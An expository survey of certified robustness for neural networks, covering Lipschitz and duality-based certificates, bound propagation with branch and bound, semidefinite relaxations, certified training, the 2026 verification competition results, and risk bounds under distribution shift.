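# Certified robustness of learning systems under distribution shift and non-convex objectives

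## What a robustness certificate is and what it can cover

A robustness certificate is a checkable proof that a learning system's answer, its average error or a solution it has computed stays within a stated bound when inputs or data change. It consists of a number, the bound, and an argument that the bound holds under assumptions stated in advance. (Engineers also speak of certifying an aircraft or a train, meaning the approval that lets it enter service. A mathematical certificate can be evidence in such an approval but is a much narrower thing.)

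The demand for such proofs goes back to the early 2010s, when researchers found that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can make a neural network assign it to a different class. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), describes a recurring pattern in which a defense worked against the known attacks and then failed against a stronger or merely better-tuned one. A new attack cannot overturn the claim a certificate covers, because the proof applies to every change within the bound, including changes nobody has thought of trying.

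Robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A network may be very hard to fool even though there is no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier can always be certified, because a simple formula gives the distance from any input to its decision boundary, but if that distance is tiny, the certificate guarantees little. Brau and colleagues point out that these certificates show that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network mistakes a dog for a cat, the certificate proves that it will make the same mistake on slightly altered versions of the picture.

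### Fitting a model, and its risk

A learning system is a function f with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. To train it, one picks a loss ℓ(f(x), y), which measures how bad the prediction f(x) is when the right label is y, and adjusts the parameters until the average loss over a set of examples is small. The risk of the model is its average loss over the whole distribution P from which inputs and labels come:

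R(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Nobody can compute it exactly in practice, because P is known only through samples.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, traces a trained model's error to three sources. The chosen family of functions may contain nothing close to the truth (approximation error), the training set is only a sample (estimation error), and the training algorithm may stop short of the best available solution (optimization error). All three arise even if the data never change.

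### What one can certify

The narrowest certificate guarantees that one prediction stays the same over a set of inputs, such as all images within a distance ε of a given image. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. For each input in the set, compare the score of the class originally chosen with the highest score among the other classes, and let V be the largest value of the second minus the first. If V is negative, the classifier picks the same class for every input in the set. Computing V exactly means maximizing a function with many bends. For networks built from ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero), deciding whether the prediction can change is NP-complete, so no known algorithm settles every case in reasonable time.

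A broader claim is about a model's risk R(f, Q) on a changed distribution Q. Because Q is unknown, the quantity to bound is the maximum of R(f, Q) over all the distributions one wants to guard against. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call this maximization "nature's subproblem". It typically has infinitely many variables, because a distribution can put its probability anywhere. Even for one fixed distribution, the average loss is a high-dimensional integral, which is provably hard to evaluate for some very simple losses.

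One can also certify the quality of a solution to an optimization problem. Suppose a program tries to minimize an objective h and returns a point with h = 27. The value 27 is easy to verify. Whether some other point achieves 3 depends on the minimum over all points, which may be very hard to find.

In each case, any input that an attack tries gives a lower bound on V, but a certificate needs an upper bound. An attack can therefore disprove robustness by finding a counterexample, but failing to find one doesn't prove robustness. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that breaks the rule only on a very small set. If that set has length one millionth, 10,000 random trials all miss it with probability (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%. Real attacks follow slopes instead of guessing at random,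 but this function is flat almost everywhere, so they have no slope to follow. Adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst altered inputs that an attack can find, has the same problem because it reduces a lower bound on the worst loss.

### Bounding an optimum without finding it

Certificates are possible because bounding an optimum can be far easier than computing it. The simplest case uses the Lipschitz constant L of a function, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Suppose the winning class's score exceeds the runner-up's by M. The smallest score change that erases this lead lowers the winner's score by M/2 and raises the runner-up's by M/2, which moves the vector of scores a Euclidean distance of M/√2. An input change of size r moves the scores by at most L·r, so no input change smaller than M/(√2·L) can alter the answer. With scores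 of 7 and 3 and L = 2, that radius is about 1.41.

Calculating the radius takes one run of the network, given a valid Lipschitz constant L. The product of the individual layers' constants is always a valid L, but for an ordinary trained network it is usually so large that the resulting radius, though correct, is too small to be useful.

Optimization problems divide here into easy and difficult ones. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, prove the basic fact about such functions: a local minimum, lower than everything near it, is also the global minimum. Non-convex objectives, which include the training losses of neural networks, carry no such assurance. A one-variable example is

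h(x) = 10x⁶ + 24x⁵ − 15x⁴ − 40x³ + 48.

```
 60 |            *M**
    |          **    ***                 *
 48 |*        *         ****S****
    |                            **
 36 |        *                     *    *
    |       *                       ** *
 24 |                                 L
    | *    *
 12 |     *
    |  * *
  0 |   G
    +-------------------------------------
       -2        -1         0         1
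```

G is the global minimum, with loss 0. L is a local minimum with loss 27, and M is a local maximum. S is a flat shelf with loss 48, the one-variable analogue of a saddle point. The slope is zero at S, and the curve is lower on one side and higher on the other. Gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps downhill, ends at L if it starts at 2 and slows to a stop at S if it starts at −0.5. It reaches G only if it starts to the left of M.

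How could someone who has reached G prove that nothing lower exists? Here a short identity does it:

h(x) = (x + 2)² · [8x²(x − 1)² + 2(x² − 1)² + 5(x − 1.2)² + 2.8].

Every term on the right is a square or a positive number, so h is never negative, and h(−2) = 0. Finding the identity takes some work, but anyone can check it by multiplying out.

Weak duality is the general version of this trick. Let m be the minimum of h(x) over all x that satisfy a constraint g(x) ≤ 0. Choose any number λ ≥ 0, the multiplier, and let θ(λ) be the minimum of h(x) + λg(x) over all x, whether or not they satisfy the constraint. For every x that does satisfy it, λg(x) is zero or negative, and so

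θ(λ) ≤ h(x) + λg(x) ≤ h(x).

Since this holds for every allowed x, θ(λ) ≤ m. The argument does not use convexity. For a maximization problem, the same reasoning gives an upper bound.

For the problem of minimizing x₁² + x₂² subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2, the dual function is θ(λ) = 2λ − λ²/2. The multiplier λ = 1 proves that no feasible point has a value below 1.5, and λ = 2 raises that bound to 2. The point (1, 1) has a value of exactly 2, so it is optimal. The multiplier can come from a buggy solver or a guess, because the checker only has to evaluate θ, which is easy when the problem without its constraint is easy to solve. For a linear program, this means checking a list of linear conditions.

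Applying this to a neural network first requires a relaxation, an easier problem whose feasible set contains that of the hard one. Gokavarapu and colleagues replace each nonlinearity in the network with a straight-sided region, which turns the computation of V into a linear program. Any feasible solution of its dual then gives an upper bound on V. *TorchLean* (2026), a framework for neural networks in the proof-checking language Lean, has a deliberately short checking routine, which confirms that the reported score ranges are valid and that the winning class's range lies above all the others.

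The bound from weak duality can be loose, however. For example, the minimum of x over the non-negative numbers subject to x² ≥ 1 is 1, but θ(0) = 0 and θ(λ) is minus infinity for every positive λ, so the best dual bound is 0. The difference between the minimum and the best dual bound is the duality gap. It is zero for convex problems under mild conditions, but often positive for non-convex ones.

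### Kinds of guarantee

A certification method is sound if it never certifies anything false, and complete if it certifies everything that is true, given enough time. Either property alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound and one that approves everything is complete. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, explains that a sound verifier misses no violation but may raise false alarms, while a complete one raises no false alarms. Because exact verification takes so much computation, methods for large networks generally keep soundness and give up completeness. The usual example is bound propagation, which pushes ranges of values through the network layer by layer.

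Soundness also depends on the assumptions behind the proof. Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but deployed networks round at every step. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) notes that this mismatch is known to produce false certificates, in which a verifier certifies an input even though the deployed network classifies a nearby input differently.

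Guarantees also differ in whether they come before or after the computation. An a priori guarantee is a theorem that a method will succeed whenever certain assumptions hold, such as the fact that every local minimum of a convex function is global. Users often cannot test whether their data meet the assumptions. An a posteriori certificate, like the identity for h above, is a check on one computed answer. It avoids much of this problem, but the check may be inconclusive.

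Finally, a guarantee can be deterministic or probabilistic. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) classes network verification as deterministic and randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input, as probabilistic. The vote share is an estimate, so the certificate has a small probability of being wrong, and reducing that probability takes more copies. Statements about risk are nearly always probabilistic because the sample may be unrepresentative by chance.

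### How data can change, and by how much

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is used on. Types of shift differ in which part of the distribution stays the same.

In covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but the label probabilities for each input stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The images are darker, but what counts as a pedestrian is the same.

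Under label shift, label frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses the standard example of diagnosing a disease from symptoms as the disease becomes more common. Suppose 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people have a fever. Someone with a fever has a 7.5% chance of being sick if 1% of people are sick, and a 47% chance if 10% are. The correct prediction for the same symptom changes even though the disease causes fever as often as before.

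In concept shift, also called concept drift, the labelling rule changes, so the same input calls for a different label. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* chapter gives the example of names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States. This type of shift is the most dangerous for a certificate because it cannot be detected from unlabelled data. Gokavarapu and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model always answers 0, every label in training is 0 and every label in use is 1. The risk then goes from 0 to 1, even if the inputs hardly change.

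We need a measure of a shift's size to bound its effect. Suppose a sensor reads either 0 or 10, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 under distribution P, and 0.5 and 0.5 under distribution Q. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event, which is 0.2 here. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Here, a mass of 0.2 must travel 10 units, so the distance is 2. If the readings were 0 and 0.1 instead, the total variation distance would still be 0.2, but the Wasserstein distance would fall to 0.02.

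Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical optimal transport*, explain the difference by treating total variation as a transport cost too, one that equals 1 for every move, however short. Total variation is therefore a poor measure of gradual drift. Yao and Zhang (2026), in *The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching*, note that two distributions, each concentrated on a single point, have total variation 1 whether the points are 0.001 or 1,000 apart.

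If a fixed function of the input has Lipschitz constant L, moving the distribution a Wasserstein distance W changes the function's average by at most L·W. For example, a function that equals 0.1 at reading 0 and 0.6 at reading 10 has L = 0.05. Its average rises from 0.25 under P to 0.35 under Q, and this increase of 0.10 equals the bound L·W = 0.05 × 2.

### Adapting to the unknown

A certificate bounds the effect that changed conditions can have on a fixed model, but another way to handle unknown conditions is to adapt to them. A method is adaptive if it performs about as well as one designed with advance knowledge of some hidden feature of the problem. For example, a user can recover a curve from noisy measurements by averaging neighbouring points. Averaging over wide stretches suits a smooth curve and narrow stretches suit a jagged one, but the user doesn't know which kind of curve it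 is. An adaptive method chooses the width from the measurements and achieves nearly the same error as the best width would. The hidden feature may also be the rank of a matrix (the number of independent patterns that make it up) or, for a system in continuous use, the current distribution of its data. Adapting can make the error small, but it doesn't by itself let the user prove a bound on the error, as a certificate does.

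## Verifying a neural network's output over a set of inputs

To certify a single prediction, a verifier has to bound V, the largest violation over a set of inputs X. Let m(x) be the margin, the score of the right class minus the score of a rival class. Then

V = max −m(x) over all x in X,

and V must be negative for every rival, which takes nine bounds if there are ten classes. Verifiers usually flip the sign and look for a lower bound on the smallest margin, which has to come out positive.

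### Why the exact answer is expensive

A ReLU network alternates linear layers, which compute z = Wx + b, with ReLUs, which output a = max(0, z). The ReLUs are the only nonlinear part of the problem. If z can be negative or positive, the graph of a ReLU is a bent line, which is not a convex set because a segment between points on either side of the bend leaves the graph. Minimizing the margin over such constraints is therefore a non-convex problem.

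A ReLU outputs z when z is positive (active) and 0 when z is negative (inactive). Once we fix the state of every ReLU, the network becomes a linear function, and a linear program finds the smallest margin. But there can be too many combinations of states to check each one. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, call a ReLU unstable if the known range of z leaves its state open. Each unstable ReLU doubles the number of combinations, so 50 of them give about 10¹⁵. Many combinations are impossible, and good verifiers avoid checking most of the others one by one, but every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case.

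The methods are easiest to follow on a network small enough to work out by hand:

f(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for x in [−1, 1].

The two ReLUs add up to |x|, so the margin is f(x) = 1.5 − |x|. Its minimum over the interval is 0.5, at both ends. The margin stays positive, so the prediction doesn't change anywhere in the interval, and a verifier has to prove this from the weights alone.

### From intervals to linear bounds

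The method that takes the least computation passes a range of values through the network. The lowest possible value of a weighted sum uses the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight. A ReLU turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

In the example, x and −x both range over [−1, 1], so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, and f is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is sound but too loose to certify that f is positive. f could equal −0.5 only if both ReLUs output 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as unrelated, and in a deep network the resulting error grows from layer to layer.

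The triangle relaxation preserves the link between a ReLU and its input. It replaces the bent line over [l, u] with the smallest convex set that contains it, a triangle with three edges:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Here the upper edges are ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When we add them, x cancels and the sum is at most 1. So f is at least 0.5, which proves that the prediction is stable. In this example the bound equals the exact minimum of f, but usually there is a gap between them. The upper edge is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the vertical distance is −lu/(u − l).

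With triangles in place of ReLUs, the problem becomes a linear program. Solving it for a large network is slow, though, and finding good values of l and u for every ReLU takes further linear programs. Linear bound propagation avoids the solver by working backwards from the output:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLU outputs.
2. Replace each output with a straight line on the safe side. If its weight is negative, use the upper edge of the triangle. If its weight is positive, use a line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1, which never rises above the ReLU.
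3. Substitute z = Wa + b, where a now stands for the outputs of the layer before, and repeat until only the input x is left.
4. Minimize the resulting linear function c·x + d over the input set. For a box, this means picking the low or high end of each coordinate according to the sign of its coefficient. For a ball of radius r around x̂, the minimum is c·x̂ − r‖c‖ + d.

Every slope α gives a valid bound, but some slopes give much tighter ones. The slopes affect only the upper bound on f, because both ReLUs have negative weights. The true maximum of f is 1.5. Replacing the two ReLUs with the lower lines αx and −βx gives f ≤ 1.5 + (β − α)x, which can be as large as 1.5 + |β − α|. Equal slopes therefore give the exact maximum, while α = 1 and β = 0 give 2.5, which is looser than the 1.5 from plain intervals.

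α-CROWN, a 2021 method, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound. It can stop at any time because every setting of the slopes gives a valid lower bound, just as any multiplier does in weak duality. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that bound propagation of this kind scales to networks with millions of neurons.

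### Branch and bound

If the lower bound is negative, either the network misclassifies some input in the set or the relaxation is too loose. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) distinguish these cases by running the actual network on x*, the input where the linear bound is lowest. If the margin there is also negative, x* disproves robustness and the search ends. Otherwise, x* is a spurious counterexample, which exists only in the relaxed problem.

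The verifier then picks an unstable ReLU and treats z ≥ 0 and z < 0 as separate cases. The chosen ReLU is linear in each case, so its error disappears, and the ranges of other ReLUs often shrink too. Splitting the example at 0 makes even interval bounds exact. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so f is at least 0.5. By symmetry, the same bound holds for x between −1 and 0.

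Cases with a positive bound are finished, and the verifier splits the rest again. The method is complete because, after enough splits, no unstable ReLUs remain and each case is a linear program. β-CROWN extends α-CROWN by attaching a multiplier β to each split, which lets bound propagation use the condition z ≥ 0 without calling a solver.

Much depends on which ReLU to split, and the one with the widest input range is not always the best choice. Li and colleagues give the example of two ReLUs with equal weight, A with inputs from −2 to 18 and B with inputs from −4 to 4. If A's input is 8 and B's is 0 at the spurious counterexample, the upper edge of A's triangle is 1.0 too high and B's is 2.0 too high, so splitting B removes twice as much error.

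A bad split wastes the most computation near the start of the search, because both halves then repeat the same work. Davis and colleagues therefore look two levels ahead when choosing the first few splits. They favor splits that settle many other ReLUs in both halves, preferring five in each to nine in one and one in the other. Their method solved up to 57% more tasks than the existing rules for choosing splits.

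One can also split the input set itself. If an attacker may change any five pixels of a 28 × 28 image to any value, there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose the pixels. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) branches on which pixels may change, so a single bound can rule out many choices at once. The method verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, compared with 42.5% for the strongest earlier method. On convolutional networks, the usual type for images, the figures were 85.9% and 61.4%.

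### Euclidean balls and semidefinite bounds

Ranges suit an input set in which each pixel may change by up to ε, because that set is a box. They are a poor fit for a Euclidean ball in n dimensions, because the corners of the smallest box around it are √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far for a 784-pixel image.

Semidefinite relaxations handle balls better. They express a = ReLU(z) as three conditions, a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0. They then replace each product of two variables with a new variable, and these new variables form a matrix M. For any real input, M is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. The relaxation keeps this property but drops the requirement that the entries equal the products they replaced. Because M contains products of different neurons' values, it captures how those values vary together. The drawback is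 the size of M, and Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit at about 10,000 neurons.

SDP-CROWN (2025) uses semidefinite reasoning only to derive tighter linear bounds for each layer, then propagates them as before. It encloses the possible values at each layer in an axis-aligned ellipsoid. The next layer's weights rotate and stretch this ellipsoid, and enclosing the result in another axis-aligned ellipsoid can add a lot of empty space. The added space is small only if training has kept the network's Lipschitz constant low.

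The affine-image method that Chiu and colleagues published in November 2026 keeps the rotated, stretched shape. Doing this exactly would reintroduce a large semidefinite condition, so they replace it with a stricter test that is easy to compute. A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite whenever each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The method rescales the rows to make this test less strict, and optimizes the scaling along with the slopes.

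The table shows verified accuracy, the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 of small color photographs in ten classes. The attack column is an upper limit on verified accuracy, because the network misclassified the remaining images either without an attack or under one.

| Network and radius | Attack limit | Affine-image with branch and bound | Affine-image alone | SDP-CROWN | β-CROWN | α-CROWN |
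|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-small NOR, 0.15 | 98 | 86.5 | 69 | 42 | 29.5 | 3 |
| MNIST, CNN-small ADV, 0.25 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.5 | 33 | 2.5 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small NOR, 8/255 | 75.5 | 61.5 | 51.5 | 34.5 | 24 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 63.5 | 49 | 39.5 | 9 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 53 | 42 | 37.5 | 14.5 | 12.5 | 0.5 |

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants certified no images on these five networks. With branch and bound, the affine-image method took between 7 and 49 seconds per image on average, while β-CROWN took more than 100. On CIFAR-10, nobody has found either an attack or a proof for 14.5% of the images given to CNN-A-Adv. On networks that training had made smooth, where SDP-CROWN already worked well, the affine-image method alone gained between 2 and 11.5 percentage points.

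### Certified training

One can also train a network to be easier to verify. Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, often computed with interval arithmetic, whereas adversarial training minimizes only a lower bound. Interval bounds are too loose to be useful for an ordinary network, but certified training adjusts the weights until the bounds become informative. This restricts the functions the network can learn and lowers its accuracy on unperturbed inputs. MTL-IBP, a current method, reduces this restriction by combining the interval loss with the loss on adversarial examples.

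*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for six networks trained with MTL-IBP. An ε of 8/255 means that each color value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 8. TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

| Data and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
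| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Good classifiers trained without regard to certification exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Training a classifier to be certifiably robust to changes of 8/255 therefore lowers its ordinary accuracy by close to 40 percentage points, and the certificate still covers only about a third of the test images.

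The timeouts come from running the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on 10,000 test images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 reached the limit without an answer, taking about 35 days of computing in total. Because of these timeouts, it is not known which of the two networks is more robust at 2/255. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if it is robust on every image that timed out, its true robust accuracy is 74.61%, while the narrower network's is at most 72.62%.

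### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2026, thirteen tools ran on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool must either report that the property holds or supply an input that violates it. A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and a timeout earns nothing. The organizers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. With 24 benchmarks in the main track, the highest possible score was 2,400.

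α,β-CROWN, which combines optimized slopes with branch and bound on a graphics card, won with 2344.0 points and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks. Vibecheck came second with 2278.6. Two researchers at Stony Brook University, one of them a competition organizer, had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months. PyRAT followed with 1813.6 points and NeuralSAT with 1725.5.

Some verification problems that were once hard are now routine. One benchmark uses 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 tasks within a limit of about two minutes per task. α,β-CROWN also verified all 18 tasks on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some allowed only one pixel to change. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, can be hard to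 verify even when they are small. On a benchmark of two transformer image classifiers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN verified 123 of 200 tasks.

The organizers also counted incorrect results, including reported violations that lacked a valid counterexample:

| Tool | Incorrect results |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
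| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |
| Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright, n2v | 0 |

Agate's developer partly blames a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. SobolBox, by contrast, infers that a property holds from well-spread sample points, which its developer acknowledges is unsound. On a benchmark of image generators, it answered 19 of 21 tasks correctly, but the penalties for the two wrong answers reduced its score there to zero.

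These counts are probably too low. A valid counterexample settles disagreements between tools, so a tool that wrongly reports that a property holds usually loses points only if another tool finds the violation. On the benchmark with the two small transformers, ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, far more than any other tool could verify, and received full marks. ACT may have been right, but the benchmark's designers had removed most of the images on which a standard attack could succeed, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

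Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, addresses this by planting counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. It revealed one incorrect result from α,β-CROWN and eight from NeuralSAT.

### Rounding errors and checkable proofs

A verifier with no bugs can still be wrong because computers round numbers. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, while adding 2 gives 16,777,218. Two machines running the same network can compute different scores for the same image if they add the numbers in a different order.

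Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small tolerance. A property could then be true as written but false with the tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organizers recompute the output with one fixed version of the software. If the recomputed output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result cannot count against tools that reported the opposite. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on extremely close cases still depends on how that software rounds.

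A verifier can account for rounding error in its own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say the tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. This guarantee does not necessarily extend to a network deployed on different hardware that adds numbers in a different order.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verifier that reports that a property holds usually provides nothing to check. A proof-producing verifier would also output its list of cases, with the slopes and multipliers that make each bound positive. A separate program could then confirm that the cases cover the whole input set and recompute the bounds in exact arithmetic. For f, the proof would consist of two cases, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, each with the bound 0.5.

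Such a checker can be short, like the one in TorchLean, and users would no longer have to trust a large program, whether people or an AI wrote it. However, a proof for a hard property may contain an enormous number of cases. The competition's organizers hope to require proofs eventually, but for now they accept answers without them.

### Describing realistic shifts with a generative model

Limits on pixel changes are easy to write down, but they describe fog or a tilted camera poorly. A slight tilt moves every edge in the picture, which changes many pixels by a large amount. A limit loose enough to allow the tilted picture would also allow pictures that look nothing like the original.

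Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, proposed learning the input set from examples. One collects pairs of images, each with an original and a changed version, and trains a generator G(x, z). It takes the original x and a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, and produces a changed version. The input set then contains every image that the generator makes from x with codes in a ball:

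S(x) = {G(x, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ}.

As z moves through the ball, the fog might thicken or the light might dim. Wong and Kolter use a conditional variational autoencoder, a generator that also learns which codes are typical for each x. They prove that if the autoencoder's training loss is low enough, some code within a bounded distance produces an image close to the real changed version. Both the distance and the error shrink as training improves, though they note that the theoretical limits may not be achievable in practice.

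*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori et al., 2022) turns this into a verification problem by feeding the generator's output into the classifier and treating the two as one network with input z. A proof over the ball of codes then covers every image in S(x), although no simple formula describes that set.

The obstacle was the generator's last layer, which usually applies a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, to each pixel value. There are 784 sigmoids for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and splitting a sigmoid in two leaves two curved pieces. Wu and colleagues start with rough straight-line bounds. Only when these lead to a spurious counterexample do they add a line with a single bend, which touches the curve at that point and excludes the counterexample. For one pair of networks on MNIST, this raised the average certified δ from 0.139 with branch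 and bound alone to 0.157.

They then tested ordinarily trained classifiers on 100 correctly classified images per type of shift. The table shows how many images they could certify:

| Shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear (slanting) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

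Wu and colleagues measure δ relative to the spread of codes that each generator has learned, so the same δ can mean a mild change for one shift and a severe one for another. Their results therefore don't show that fog is more dangerous than blur. Comparing training methods on the same shift is more reliable. On MNIST at δ = 0.1, Wu and colleagues certified 62.4% of images after ordinary training, 73.8% after adversarial training and 86.6% after training on images from a generative model.

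The proofs have since become much easier. VNN-COMP includes a benchmark based on this work, with 72 tasks that test whether an MNIST classifier is robust to shear. In 2026, six tools settled all 72, finding that 64 properties hold and 8 are violated.

The quality of the generator is harder to check. The certificate covers only the images the generator can produce, and a real foggy photograph may resemble one of them without matching it. When a proof fails, Wu and colleagues can inspect the counterexample to see whether the classifier misclassified a plausible image or the generator produced an implausible one. A successful proof provides no such image, so a generator that has learned too narrow a range of fog can go unnoticed. To test for this, Wong and Kolter take real image pairs that were not in the training data and measure how closely the generator can reproduce the changed image in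 each pair.

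## Certifying average error when the data distribution moves a bounded distance

Verifying a network input by input requires a list of inputs, but someone deploying a model usually wants to know how often it will be wrong on unseen inputs. That requires a bound on the risk over every distribution that might replace the training distribution P.

Let ℓ(z) be the loss of a fixed model on an example z = (x, y), an input together with its label. For a radius ρ, the worst-case risk is

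R_ρ = max E_Q[ℓ(Z)] over all distributions Q within distance ρ of P.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model to make R_ρ small. Certifying an existing model requires only an upper bound on R_ρ. The choice of distance determines which shifts the certificate covers and what one has to know about the model.

### Radius times slope

For the Wasserstein distance, the earlier bound L·W on the change in a function's average applies to the loss as well, and its proof takes two lines. A transport plan pairs each example Z from P with the place Z′ it moves to, so that the moved examples have distribution Q. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L, then

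E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ] = E[ℓ(Z′) − ℓ(Z)] ≤ L · E‖Z′ − Z‖.

The left side doesn't depend on the plan, so we can pick the plan with the least average distance, which gives

R_ρ ≤ R(f, P) + ρL.

*First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) extends this argument to squared distances, where the increase is at most L times the square root of the radius.

The error rate is the average of the 0-1 loss, which has no finite Lipschitz constant because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. One can replace this loss with a ramp, which equals 1 when the margin is negative and falls linearly to 0 as the margin grows. The ramp is never below the 0-1 loss, so its average is an upper bound on the error rate.

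Suppose the ramp loss averages 4% on P and has slope 2. At radius 0.05, the error is at most 0.04 + 0.05 × 2 = 14%. If the only slope available is the product of three layer norms, each equal to 4, the slope is 64 and the bound is 0.04 + 0.05 × 64 = 324%, which is vacuous. Any slope above 19.2 gives a bound over 100%, and a guarantee of 10% would need a slope of at most 1.2. Bound propagation can give a smaller slope than the product of norms, and adding random noise to the inputs limits the slope regardless of the weights.

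A radius of 0.05 allows every example to move by 0.05, or 5% of the examples to move by 1 while the rest stay fixed, so a bound on the loss's slope that holds only near the data is not enough. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) also considers a stricter distance that caps how far each example may move. The worst-case risk is then essentially the average, over the examples, of the worst loss within the cap. A network verifier bounds this worst loss one image at a time.

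### A penalty on distance

The constant L comes from the steepest place anywhere, even if no data lie near it. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, obtained a finer bound from duality. Let c(z, z₀) be the cost of moving an example from z₀ to z, here half the squared distance, and let ρ limit the average cost. Choose a penalty γ ≥ 0 and define, for each example z₀,

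φ_γ(z₀) = max over z of ℓ(z) − γc(z, z₀).

By this definition, ℓ(z) ≤ φ_γ(z₀) + γc(z, z₀) for every pair of points. Averaging over a transport plan with cost at most ρ gives

R_ρ ≤ γρ + E_P[φ_γ(Z)].

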